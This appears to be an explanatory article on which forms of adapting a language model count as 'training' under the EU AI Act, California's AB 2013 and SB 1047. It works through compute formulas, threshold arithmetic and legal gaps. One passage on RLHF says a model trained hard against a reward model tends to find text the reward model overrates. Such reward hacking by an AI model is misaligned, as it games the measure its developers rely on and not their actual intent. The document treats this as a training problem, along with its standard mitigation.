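# Which Forms of Model Adaptation Count as Training for Oversight Purposes

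## How a language model is built, changed and used

Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it to bring its outputs closer to what its developer wants. Laws on AI rely heavily on the term. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, uses the amount of computation spent on training to identify the models subject to the heaviest duties. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, considers the same quantity when deciding whether a company that alters someone else's model becomes responsible for the result.

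Training is only one way to change what a language model does. A company can also rewrite the instructions that the model reads before each conversation, connect it to a store of documents, or show it a few worked examples. These changes may alter the model's behaviour considerably without changing any of the numbers inside it. Lawyers, regulators and AI researchers are still working out whether such changes should count as training for oversight purposes, and the answer depends partly on which part of the system each one changes.

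### Weights, context and the forward pass

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The network multiplies those numbers by numbers of its own and adds up the results, repeating this through many layers, then outputs a probability for every token that could follow. One run of the network from text to prediction is called a forward pass. To produce a paragraph, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

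The numbers inside the network are its weights, also called parameters. A large model has billions of them, and they store whatever it learned in training. The text that goes into the model is the context. It includes the user's question and usually also standing instructions from the company that runs the service (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents the software has fetched.

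An ordinary forward pass uses the model's weights without changing them. A chatbot can greet a user by name ten messages into a conversation because the name is still in the context. The model has not learned the name in the technical sense, and once the name drops out of the context, the model has no trace of it.

### How training changes a weight

Training does alter the weights, through a calculation called a gradient update. The gradient is a measure of how much the model's error would rise if a given weight went up slightly. The rule is

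> new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

Take a model with a single weight, which multiplies its input by that weight. Say the weight is 3 and the input is 2, so the output is 6, and the right answer was 10. A common way to score the error is to square the gap: (6 − 10)² = 16. A little calculus gives the gradient as 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising the weight would lower the error. With a step size of 0.05,

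> new weight = 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8

The same input now gives 7.6, and the error has dropped from 16 to 5.76. Another update takes the weight to 4.28, and further updates bring it closer to 5, which gives exactly the right output. Training a real model repeats this step over an enormous quantity of text, updating billions of weights at once. The calculation of the gradients is called the backward pass because it runs through the layers in reverse.

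There are two other ways to move that output closer to 10. The first is to freeze the weight at 3 and train only a second number, which starts at zero and is added to the weight, so that the output is (3 + extra) × input. One update raises the extra number to 0.8 and the output to 7.6, the same result as before, but the original weight is still 3. The second is to leave all the stored numbers alone and change the input. An input of 3 instead of 2 gives an output of 9, which is closer to 10 than the 7.6 reached by one round of training. Because the stored numbers haven't changed, an input of 2 still gives 6.

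A toy model with one weight shows the difference between a change in the weights and a change in the output, which are easy to confuse, though it proves nothing about how large models behave.

### The main methods, by what they alter

The common ways of shaping a language model fall into the same groups as the changes to the toy.

| What changes | Method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Pretraining | In the first and largest training run, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. |
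| Stored weights | Fine-tuning | A developer continues the updates on a smaller, chosen set of data. |
| Stored weights | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | A developer adjusts the weights so that outputs score higher on a learned measure of human preference. |
| Added weights | LoRA adapter (low-rank adaptation) | A developer trains a small add-on while the original weights stay fixed. |
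| Context only | Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Software fetches documents when a request arrives and places them in the context. |
| Context only | In-context learning | The model performs a task from examples or instructions in the context. |

The rows are not watertight. A developer can run RLHF through an adapter, for instance, and then the method belongs in the middle group.

Pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ greatly in cost, and so in who can use them. In *Focusing on Fine-Tuning*, an essay for lawyers and policymakers, Ohm (2024) estimated that pretraining costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, fine-tuning costs from a few dollars to millions, and in-context learning costs only the negligible amount needed to process a prompt. Only the richest companies and countries can pretrain a large model. Anyone with a pretrained model, some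 data and the know-how can fine-tune one, and every chatbot user can write a prompt. A legal definition of training that covered only pretraining would therefore bind a small number of firms, while one that included prompting would, read literally, bind every chatbot user.

### Counting computation

For a threshold, a regulator needs something it can measure. The EU chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: roughly, one addition or one multiplication of two decimal numbers. (Hardware makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second. Here it is a total, not a speed.)

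A simple estimate needs only two facts about a model, its number of parameters and the number of tokens in its training. For each weight and each token, a forward pass performs one multiplication and one addition, which is how *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counted it. The backward pass costs about twice as much. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for Earth-observation data, sets out why: two operations carry the error signal back towards the previous layer, and two more work out the gradient for the weight itself. That makes six in all, so

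> C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend this formula as one way to make the estimate, and apply it to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

> 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

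This falls a little short of 10²³ FLOP, the level above which the Commission normally regards a model that generates language as general-purpose. Another model in the same annex has only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but exceeds the threshold at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data, so a small model trained on enough data can use more compute than a larger one.

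The formula leaves out some of the computation, including part of what the network does to relate the tokens in a text to one another. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for three models in Meta's Llama 2 family, and the totals were 1.12 to 1.20 times as high. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 per cent margin of error, so the formula is accurate enough for models of that kind.

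By the same arithmetic, later changes can look small. Suppose a company fine-tunes the 3.8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of its own records. This takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or one part in 330,000 of the original training. Using an adapter instead would reduce the computation by only about a third. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) shows that freezing the original weights removes only the final two of the six operations, since the signal still has to travel forward and back through the whole network.

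Retrieval needs only forward passes. Reading a 10,000-token manual into the context takes about 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, but none of this is training compute because the weights don't change. The fine-tuning therefore adds very little to the total measured against a training-compute threshold, and reading the manual adds nothing. Experiments are needed to show whether behaviour changes in roughly the same proportion.

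### Models, systems and the people who change them

People usually use a language model through a product that adds a chat window, a system prompt, filters that block certain requests or answers, and perhaps a search tool. Regulators call the whole product an AI system. The AI Act sets separate duties for systems and models, so the boundary between them affects which duties apply.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, found no consistent boundary between models and systems in the academic literature or in more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and they propose their own. They define a model as the trained parameters together with the architecture, which specifies how the network applies them. A system is one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts. By these definitions, an adapter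 is part of the model because it consists of trained parameters that work only in combination with the rest. The system prompt and the document store behind a RAG application are outside the model. Filters are harder to classify because some are hand-written rules and others are small trained networks.

This fits the AI Act reasonably well. Under recital 97, models are components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. The European Commission applies the same reasoning to AI agents, which are products that carry out tasks with some independence. It says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has an interface. Industry usage is looser. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, and Sun and colleagues note that companies often sell a model bundled with its filters and instructions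 and call the whole bundle a model.

The other distinction is between the original developer, who built the model, and a downstream modifier, who is someone else who changes it without acting on the original developer's behalf. They are usually easy to tell apart, but many developers let customers fine-tune a model remotely. The customer supplies the data, the updates run on the developer's machines, and the customer never receives the weights. The European Commission leaves the question of who has modified the model in that situation to case-by-case assessment, and suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

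Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe any output of a customised model as the joint product of the original developer and the customiser. To trace the source of a fault, they suggest keeping an unmodified copy of the model and testing whether it produces the same fault. If it does not, the customisation is the more likely cause. The test is sensible, but it requires that somebody kept the copy and that the developer has not since withdrawn that version.

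### Three jobs for one word

In AI oversight the word "training" does three jobs, and a method that counts for one of them may not count for another.

One use of a compute threshold is to determine which models a rule covers. The EU uses 10²³ FLOP this way, along with a higher threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning risk on the scale of a whole society or market. Developers of models above the higher threshold must assess and reduce those risks.

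The word also helps determine who is responsible. The Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a model and places it on the market under their own name. In the European Commission's view, a downstream modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, that would mean further training on over 1.1 trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet this threshold.

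The AI Act relies much less on compute for deciding when somebody must assess safety again. Providers of models with systemic risk must keep assessing them for as long as the models exist. High-risk systems, such as those that decide on access to essential services, need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines this, without mentioning weights or training, as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

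Generating artificial text for training involves only forward passes and changes no weights, yet the European Commission tells developers to include that computation when they measure a model against the 10²⁵ threshold, unless the resulting data is publicly accessible. The total includes computation used to generate samples that the developer discarded. The treatment of fine-tuning depends on who does it. If the original developer of a model with systemic risk fine-tunes it, the Commission treats the result as the same model, under the same continuing duty to assess. If an outside company runs the identical fine-tuning on the identical data and ends up with the same weights, it will normally not take on a model provider's duties unless it passes the one-third threshold.

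Hacker and Holweg give the example of a factory that connects a language model to its maintenance manuals through RAG. The manuals are out of date, and the model repeats an obsolete instruction that puts a technician in danger. Connecting the manuals adds nothing to the model's training compute, so the factory does not become the model's provider under the one-third test. Any duty to test the setup before the technician relied on it would have to come from a rule about reassessment, or from a rule about systems that does not depend on training.

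## What legal and technical texts mean by training

Whether the factory in that example "trained" anything depends on which definition applies. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's scope. This matters for "training" because lawmakers and standards bodies have written at least four different ideas of it into their texts: fitting a model's parameters, using data to build or check a system, doing anything meant to raise capability before deployment, and changing capability by any means.

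### Fitting parameters

Article 3(29) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, defines "training data" as "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters". The Act does not define "training" separately. Learnable parameters are numbers that an algorithm sets from data, such as the weights in a language model. The toy update that moved a weight from 3 to 3.8 counts as fitting in this sense, because the size of the change came from comparing an output with the right answer.

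Engineers use much the same definition. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission publish a shared AI vocabulary, *Information technology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022). It defines training as determining or improving a model's parameters by applying an algorithm to training data, and retraining as updating a trained model by training it on different data. Fine-tuning is therefore a form of retraining. The vocabulary also describes continuous learning as "incremental training" during operation, so training can continue after release.

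A draft amendment on generative AI, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, does not count retrieval as training. It describes RAG as a way to give a model new data "without the need to fine tune or retrain the model", so by that standard the factory did no training.

### Using data to build or check a system

California's Assembly Bill 2013, enacted in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used to train it. Under the law, training a system "includes testing, validating, or fine tuning by the developer" (AGORA's archive copy, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024).

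Suppose a company tests its model on 500 exam questions, which changes none of the model's weights. The ISO/IEC vocabulary requires test data to be separate from training data, so the questions cannot be training data under it, but AB 2013 counts them as data used to train the model. That definition is odd from an engineering standpoint, but it suits a disclosure law, because a narrower one would let a developer keep a dataset out of the public summary by labelling it validation data.

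The summary must cover twelve items, including who owns the data, roughly how many data points there are, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. The law does not require a safety test. The first summaries were due by January 1, 2026, for systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must provide a new summary before each new release or "substantial modification".

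A substantial modification is any update that materially changes how the system functions or performs. Retraining and fine-tuning are examples, but a rewritten system prompt or a new document store could qualify too. An update can therefore trigger the duty to post documentation even though the documentation may not have to cover it. If a company relaunches its chatbot with a medical library attached, it may well have to post documentation, but the documentation concerns data used "to train" the system, and the statute does not list retrieval as a form of training. The statute also requires a summary of datasets "used in the development" of the system, which arguably covers the library, so it is unclear whether the company must disclose it.

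### Raising capability before deployment

The AI Act contains a second account of training in recital 111, which explains the Act's compute threshold. There, the European Union (2024) counts the computation used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding on their own, but this one is the basis for the European Commission's method of counting operations.

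The recital is wider than Article 3(29) in that it counts synthetic data generation, which fits no parameters. It is narrower in two other respects, because whether an activity counts depends on its purpose and timing. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests fits parameters, but its purpose is to restrict what the model will do, so a literal reading of the recital excludes that computation. In practice, that computation would be hard to separate, since the same fine-tuning run often teaches a model both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

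Timing is similarly unclear. If a developer releases a model in March and fine-tunes it in May, the fine-tuning comes after the first deployment but before the deployment of the updated version. The recital does not specify which deployment matters.

### SB 1047's narrow and wide terms

California's Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, uses two terms for changing a model and attaches different consequences to each. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

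The bill applied to "covered models", initially those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It defined "fine-tuning" as adjusting the weights of a covered model, or of a derivative of one, "by exposing it to additional data". A broader term, "post-training modification", meant changing such a model's capabilities "by any means". Examples included fine-tuning, giving the model access to tools or data, removing safeguards, and combining the model with other software. Connecting the manuals would have been a post-training modification if the factory's model had been covered and the connection had changed what the model could do.

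Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model. This computing threshold is 30 per cent of the one for initial training. It resembles the European Commission's one-third rule, except that it does not depend on how much computation went into the original model. A model fine-tuned with less computation could be a "covered model derivative", as could an exact copy, a copy with new tools, or a copy combined with other software.

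The narrow term determined who had duties. Anyone whose fine-tuning created a new covered model became its developer, with the same obligations as a company that had trained one from scratch:

- Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft and unsafe modification, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
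- From 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor every year. It also had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

A company that fine-tuned below the threshold took on none of this.

The broad term determined what the original developer had to anticipate. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications. Testing the model only as released would not have been enough, since someone might later add tools or remove the safeguards. But adding tools did not make that person a developer.

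The original developer remained largely responsible for derivatives. It had to take reasonable care that its safeguards would prevent them from causing critical harm, and it could not release a derivative that posed an unreasonable risk. The shutdown and incident-reporting duties applied only to derivatives it controlled. If the developer had already filed a compliance statement for the original model, releasing a new derivative did not require another, but the annual statements were still required.

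### What changed before the final vote

Earlier versions of SB 1047 relied more on what a model could do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, one version counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. At one stage, the bill also covered models expected to match the capabilities that 10²⁶ operations would have produced in 2024. The legislature then replaced that alternative with the combined test of computation and cost. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi thought this change severely weakened the bill.

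A later amendment had the stranger effect of excluding copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million from the definition of a fine-tuned derivative. In the June 2024 version of the bill, every copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations was a derivative (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024). The final bill added the $10 million minimum to the definition of a new covered model, which protected smaller companies from becoming developers as computing got cheaper, but it also added the minimum to the definition of a fine-tuned derivative.

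Some arithmetic shows what that did. Take the price at which 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million. Ten million dollars then buys 10²⁵ operations, so the fine-tuning clause covered only copies that had received between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model of 500 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes far less:

> 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about $30

Unless somebody also added tools or other software, the resulting copy did not meet any part of the derivative definition. It was not an exact copy, its modification was not "unrelated to fine-tuning", and its $30 cost was well short of $10 million. Nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, including fine-tuning done to remove safeguards, would have fallen outside the definition in the same way.

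A court might have closed the gap by treating the copy as the covered model itself, since more than 10²⁶ operations had gone into it. That reading would make the derivative category nearly redundant. The broader term "post-training modifications" limited the gap's effect in any case, because the developer's protocol had to address all such modifications, including fine-tuning, whatever they cost.

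### Five hard cases

Pretraining satisfies the first three definitions, and SB 1047 covered it separately as initial training. Some less familiar operations are more revealing.

**Rounding the weights**, or quantisation, reduces the memory and computing power a model needs. A 16-bit number can take up to 65,536 values, while a 4-bit number can take 16. Software replaces each weight with a nearby permitted value, and the simplest version uses no data. In the toy model, 4.28 might become 4, and the output for an input of 2 would fall from 8.56 to 8.

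**Merging** combines two models of the same design, often two fine-tuned versions of one original, in the hope of getting the skills of both. The simplest method averages them:

> merged weight = ½ × weight in model A + ½ × weight in model B

This too needs no data, and for a model with 3.8 billion parameters it takes about 10¹⁰ operations. Training the model of that size in the European Commission's example took 7.5 × 10²² operations.

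**Editing one fact** means calculating a small change to the weights that makes the model give a new answer to a particular question, such as who runs a certain company. With a single weight, the calculation is

> new weight = old weight + (wanted output − current output) ÷ input

With a weight of 3, an input of 2 and a wanted output of 10, the formula gives a new weight of 3 + (10 − 6) ÷ 2 = 5. It reaches this value in one step, while repeated gradient updates only approached it. Methods for real networks apply a version of this idea to a whole grid of weights and try to leave the model's other answers unchanged.

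**Distillation** trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Only the student's weights change, through ordinary gradient updates.

**A soft prompt** is a set of trained numbers that software places in front of the user's text. Gradient updates set these numbers directly, so they need not correspond to words. In the toy model, the developer freezes the weight at 3 and trains the input. The gradient for the input is 2 × (6 − 10) × 3 = −24, so one update with a step size of 0.05 moves the input from 2 to 3.2 and the output from 6 to 9.6. The developer can keep the trained numbers in a separate file.

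The table covers each change in its simplest form, made by a developer before release. The last column applies SB 1047's broad term as a general test, without the bill's size limits.

| Change | Fitting parameters (Article 3(29), ISO/IEC) | Using data (AB 2013) | Raising capability before deployment (recital 111) | Changing capability by any means (SB 1047) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding weights | No | No | No, the aim is lower cost | Only if capability shifts |
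| Merging two models | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if capability shifts |
| Editing one fact | Arguably | Arguably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Distilling into a smaller model | Yes, for the student | Yes | Yes, for the student | No, the teacher is unchanged |
| Soft prompt | Yes for a system, less clearly for a model | Yes | Yes, if meant to add capability | Yes, if capability shifts |

The parameter-fitting definition fails to cover rounding and merging, which can each alter almost every weight in the file without fitting anything to data. It is also hard to apply to some rounding methods, because using a sample of text to decide how to round somewhat resembles fitting.

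On a literal reading, AB 2013 could let a company that merges models leave the data used to train them out of its public summary. A company that downloads two models and averages their weights has used no dataset of its own, although that data shaped the result. If it then tests the merged model on exam questions, the testing counts as training under the statute, and the summary could describe only those questions.

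Recital 111 depends on the developer's purpose, so it does not cover side effects. If rounding weakened a model's refusals, it would still not count, because the developer only wanted to save memory. Merging counts if the developer hopes for a more capable model, but adding 10¹⁰ operations to a total near 10²⁵ would make a negligible difference.

A definition based on changes to an existing model does not easily cover distillation, because the teacher is unchanged and the student is a new model. SB 1047 required a derivative to be a "copy" of a covered model, which a student is not. A student trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would have fallen outside the bill's definitions, no matter how much dangerous knowledge it had learned from its teacher. Editing a fact in a model raises a separate question about what counts as a capability. Updating the name of a chief executive leaves the model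 able to do the same things as before, but correcting one step in a procedure that previously failed might let a user do something new.

The legal treatment of a soft prompt can depend on where its trained numbers are stored. Article 3(29) refers to the learnable parameters of an AI system, which can include numbers kept in a separate file. "Fine-tuning" in SB 1047 required a change to the model's own weights, so a soft prompt would probably not have qualified. It would have been a post-training modification unrelated to fine-tuning, which produced a derivative regardless of cost. A $30 soft prompt that changed the model's capabilities could therefore have created a derivative, while $30 of fine-tuning on the same data would not have.

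SB 1047 could use a broad term because the duties that depended on it fell on the original developer. If a rule used the same term to decide who must register or report, it could cover anyone who gave a covered model a spreadsheet to work from.

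## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the counting of compute

Pretraining and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights through gradient updates, so both count as training on any ordinary definition. It is harder to decide how much of the surrounding work to count toward a legal compute threshold. A developer may generate trillions of tokens of practice material, train a second network to grade answers, and discard most of those answers. The rules in the EU, California and New York treat this work differently or leave its status unclear.

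### Predicting the next token

In pretraining, the text itself supplies the right answers. The error, or loss, is

> loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

If the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. If updates raise the probability to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.69, and a probability of 1 would bring it to zero. The model makes a prediction at every position in a document, and the text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data.

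A pretrained model's average loss on a fixed body of text shows how well it predicts that text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at Anthropic, describes this loss as a measure of the model's ability to compress the information in text. A model with a low loss is not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because text on the web often does.

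### Learning from human preferences

RLHF was an early remedy. The developer usually first fine-tunes the model on answers that people have written. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and people rank the answers to create the preference data.

A second network, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that reproduces the rankings. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

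> probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the probability is 73 per cent. If people did prefer A, the update widens the gap.

In the last stage, the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and gradient updates make the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model trained hard against it will tend to find strange text that it overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

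> adjusted reward = score − β × ln(probability under current model ÷ probability under starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that scores 2.0 and is 8 times as likely under the current model as under the starting model gets an adjusted reward of 1.79. Another answer that scores 2.1 but has become 1,000 times as likely gets only 1.41.

OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early large demonstration of the method, shows how little computation it could take. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the amounts in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

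| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ |

InstructGPT's two later training stages together used 1.8 per cent as much computation as pretraining. Yet people preferred the answers of the full-size InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. An outside company that applied the same two stages to GPT-3 today would fall far short of the European Commission's one-third test for modifiers.

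People preferred the model largely because it followed instructions. GPT-3 could already perform many of the same tasks with a cleverly worded prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about behaviour than about the limits of what the model could do.

### Rewards for checkable answers

A developer does not need the reward model when software can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or a program that can be run against tests. In a common version of this method, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0 and two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get a signal of +0.75 and the failures get −0.25. The update makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely.

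If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer has still used computation to generate the attempts, which matters when somebody has to count it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produced the "reasoning" models of late 2024, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025), OpenAI said it had increased reinforcement learning compute by another order of magnitude. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". InstructGPT's 1.8 per cent is therefore a poor guide to current practice, although developers rarely publish the figures needed to work out the present share.

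### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If success depends on the model already finding a right answer now and then, reinforcement learning might only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt,

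> chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. The training had apparently concentrated the models on approaches they already had and made their attempts less varied. Distillation from a stronger teacher, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

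*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia, reached a different result by training for longer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. From time to time, they replaced the starting model in the drift penalty with a more recent copy of the model being trained, so that the penalty did not hold the training back. The trained model solved some problems that the original failed to solve however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest.

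Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of simple operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for combining two of them. The model could then handle longer combinations that it had not practised. It already knew the individual operations, but the skill of combining them was new. This makes it plausible that short runs on familiar problems mostly improve skills a model already has, while longer and more varied runs add new ones, though the experiments used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

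Evidence from commercial models is less controlled but covers much larger systems. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index of performance across many benchmarks. These are figures reproduced by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
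| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so the loss figures are comparable only within each company. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss barely changed while the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index, so a rule based only on pretraining would have flagged GPT-4.5 before o3.

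The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series begun in 2024), notes that the best score on a public capabilities index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's models accounted for that change. The scores of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from reinforcement learning, but later.

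None of these scores shows whether the abilities were already latent, but that may matter less for oversight than it seems, because making an existing ability reliable can raise the risk almost as much as adding a new one. A model with a 2 per cent success rate needs 50 attempts on average, while one with a 60 per cent rate needs fewer than two. The extra attempts are a small expense if a computer can check each answer for almost nothing, but they could decide whether somebody succeeds at all if checking means carrying out a laboratory procedure.

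### What the European Commission counts

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the computation "directly contributing to parameter updates". To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer must use a cumulative count, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities.

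For the Commission's own enforcement, this wider count settles the earlier doubts about how recital 111 treats refusal training and timing. The Commission says that any computation directly contributing to parameter updates should count, which includes refusal training. The wider count also makes it harder to argue that reinforcement learning falls outside the total because it only brings out capabilities the model already had.

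The Commission expects developers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life. If a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the Commission regards the updated version as the same model, now above the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the recital differently.

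Several kinds of computation stay out of even the wider count:

- training a reward model or another auxiliary network
- evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave
- exploratory research that helps only by teaching the developer's staff something
- training the teacher model used in distillation
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible.

The treatment of reinforcement learning is less clear than this list suggests. Before each update, the model has to write the answers it will learn from. Using the rough formula from earlier, generating a token takes 2 × P operations, where P is the number of parameters, and training on it takes 6 × P. If the developer generates four answers for every one it uses, and the answers are equally long, the cost per token used is

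> updates alone: 6 × P
>
> updates and all generated answers: 6 × P + (4 × 2 × P) = 14 × P

The second figure is 2.3 times the first. The answers contribute to the model's capabilities, so they belong in the cumulative count, much like discarded synthetic data. Whether they "directly" contribute to parameter updates is arguable, because no update could happen without them but generating them doesn't change any weights. The annex doesn't address this. It also excludes the compute used to train a reward model but doesn't cover the compute used to run one to score answers.

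Merging models takes little computation, but the Commission says developers should include the computation used to train the weights they combine. Averaging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is less clear when both models are fine-tuned copies of one original, since a simple sum would count the original pretraining twice.

Distillation gets much gentler treatment. Take a teacher with 500 billion parameters that a developer trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It writes a trillion tokens of private practice material, and a student model learns from them:

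> generating the material: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> training the student: 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> student's cumulative total: 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The student stays below 10²⁵ because the teacher's own training is excluded. One reason to exclude it is that a teacher can have many students, and adding its full training compute to each would put even tiny models over the threshold. But Yue and colleagues found that distillation could pass on new abilities, so the excluded compute may matter a great deal to what the student can do.

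### A total that depends on the count

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning updates and 3 × 10²⁴ to generate private synthetic data, which is enough for about 3 trillion tokens from a model with 500 billion parameters.

> parameter updates only: 6 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
>
> cumulative count: 6 × 10²⁴ + 2 × 10²⁴ + 3 × 10²⁴ = 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

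Only the wider count exceeds 10²⁵. The systemic-risk test uses that count, so the law presumes that the model belongs in the higher class.

If the developer published the data, the total would drop back to 8 × 10²⁴ without any change in the model's weights. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from everything else on the web. Publication has benefits of its own, but it would not make this model less capable.

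The permitted 30 per cent error could also put an estimate below the threshold when the true total is above it. If the true total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, for example, an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is within the permitted error. The developer must document its assumptions, so it could not simply choose a low estimate. Still, for models this close to the threshold, the choice of method could determine whether the estimate reaches it.

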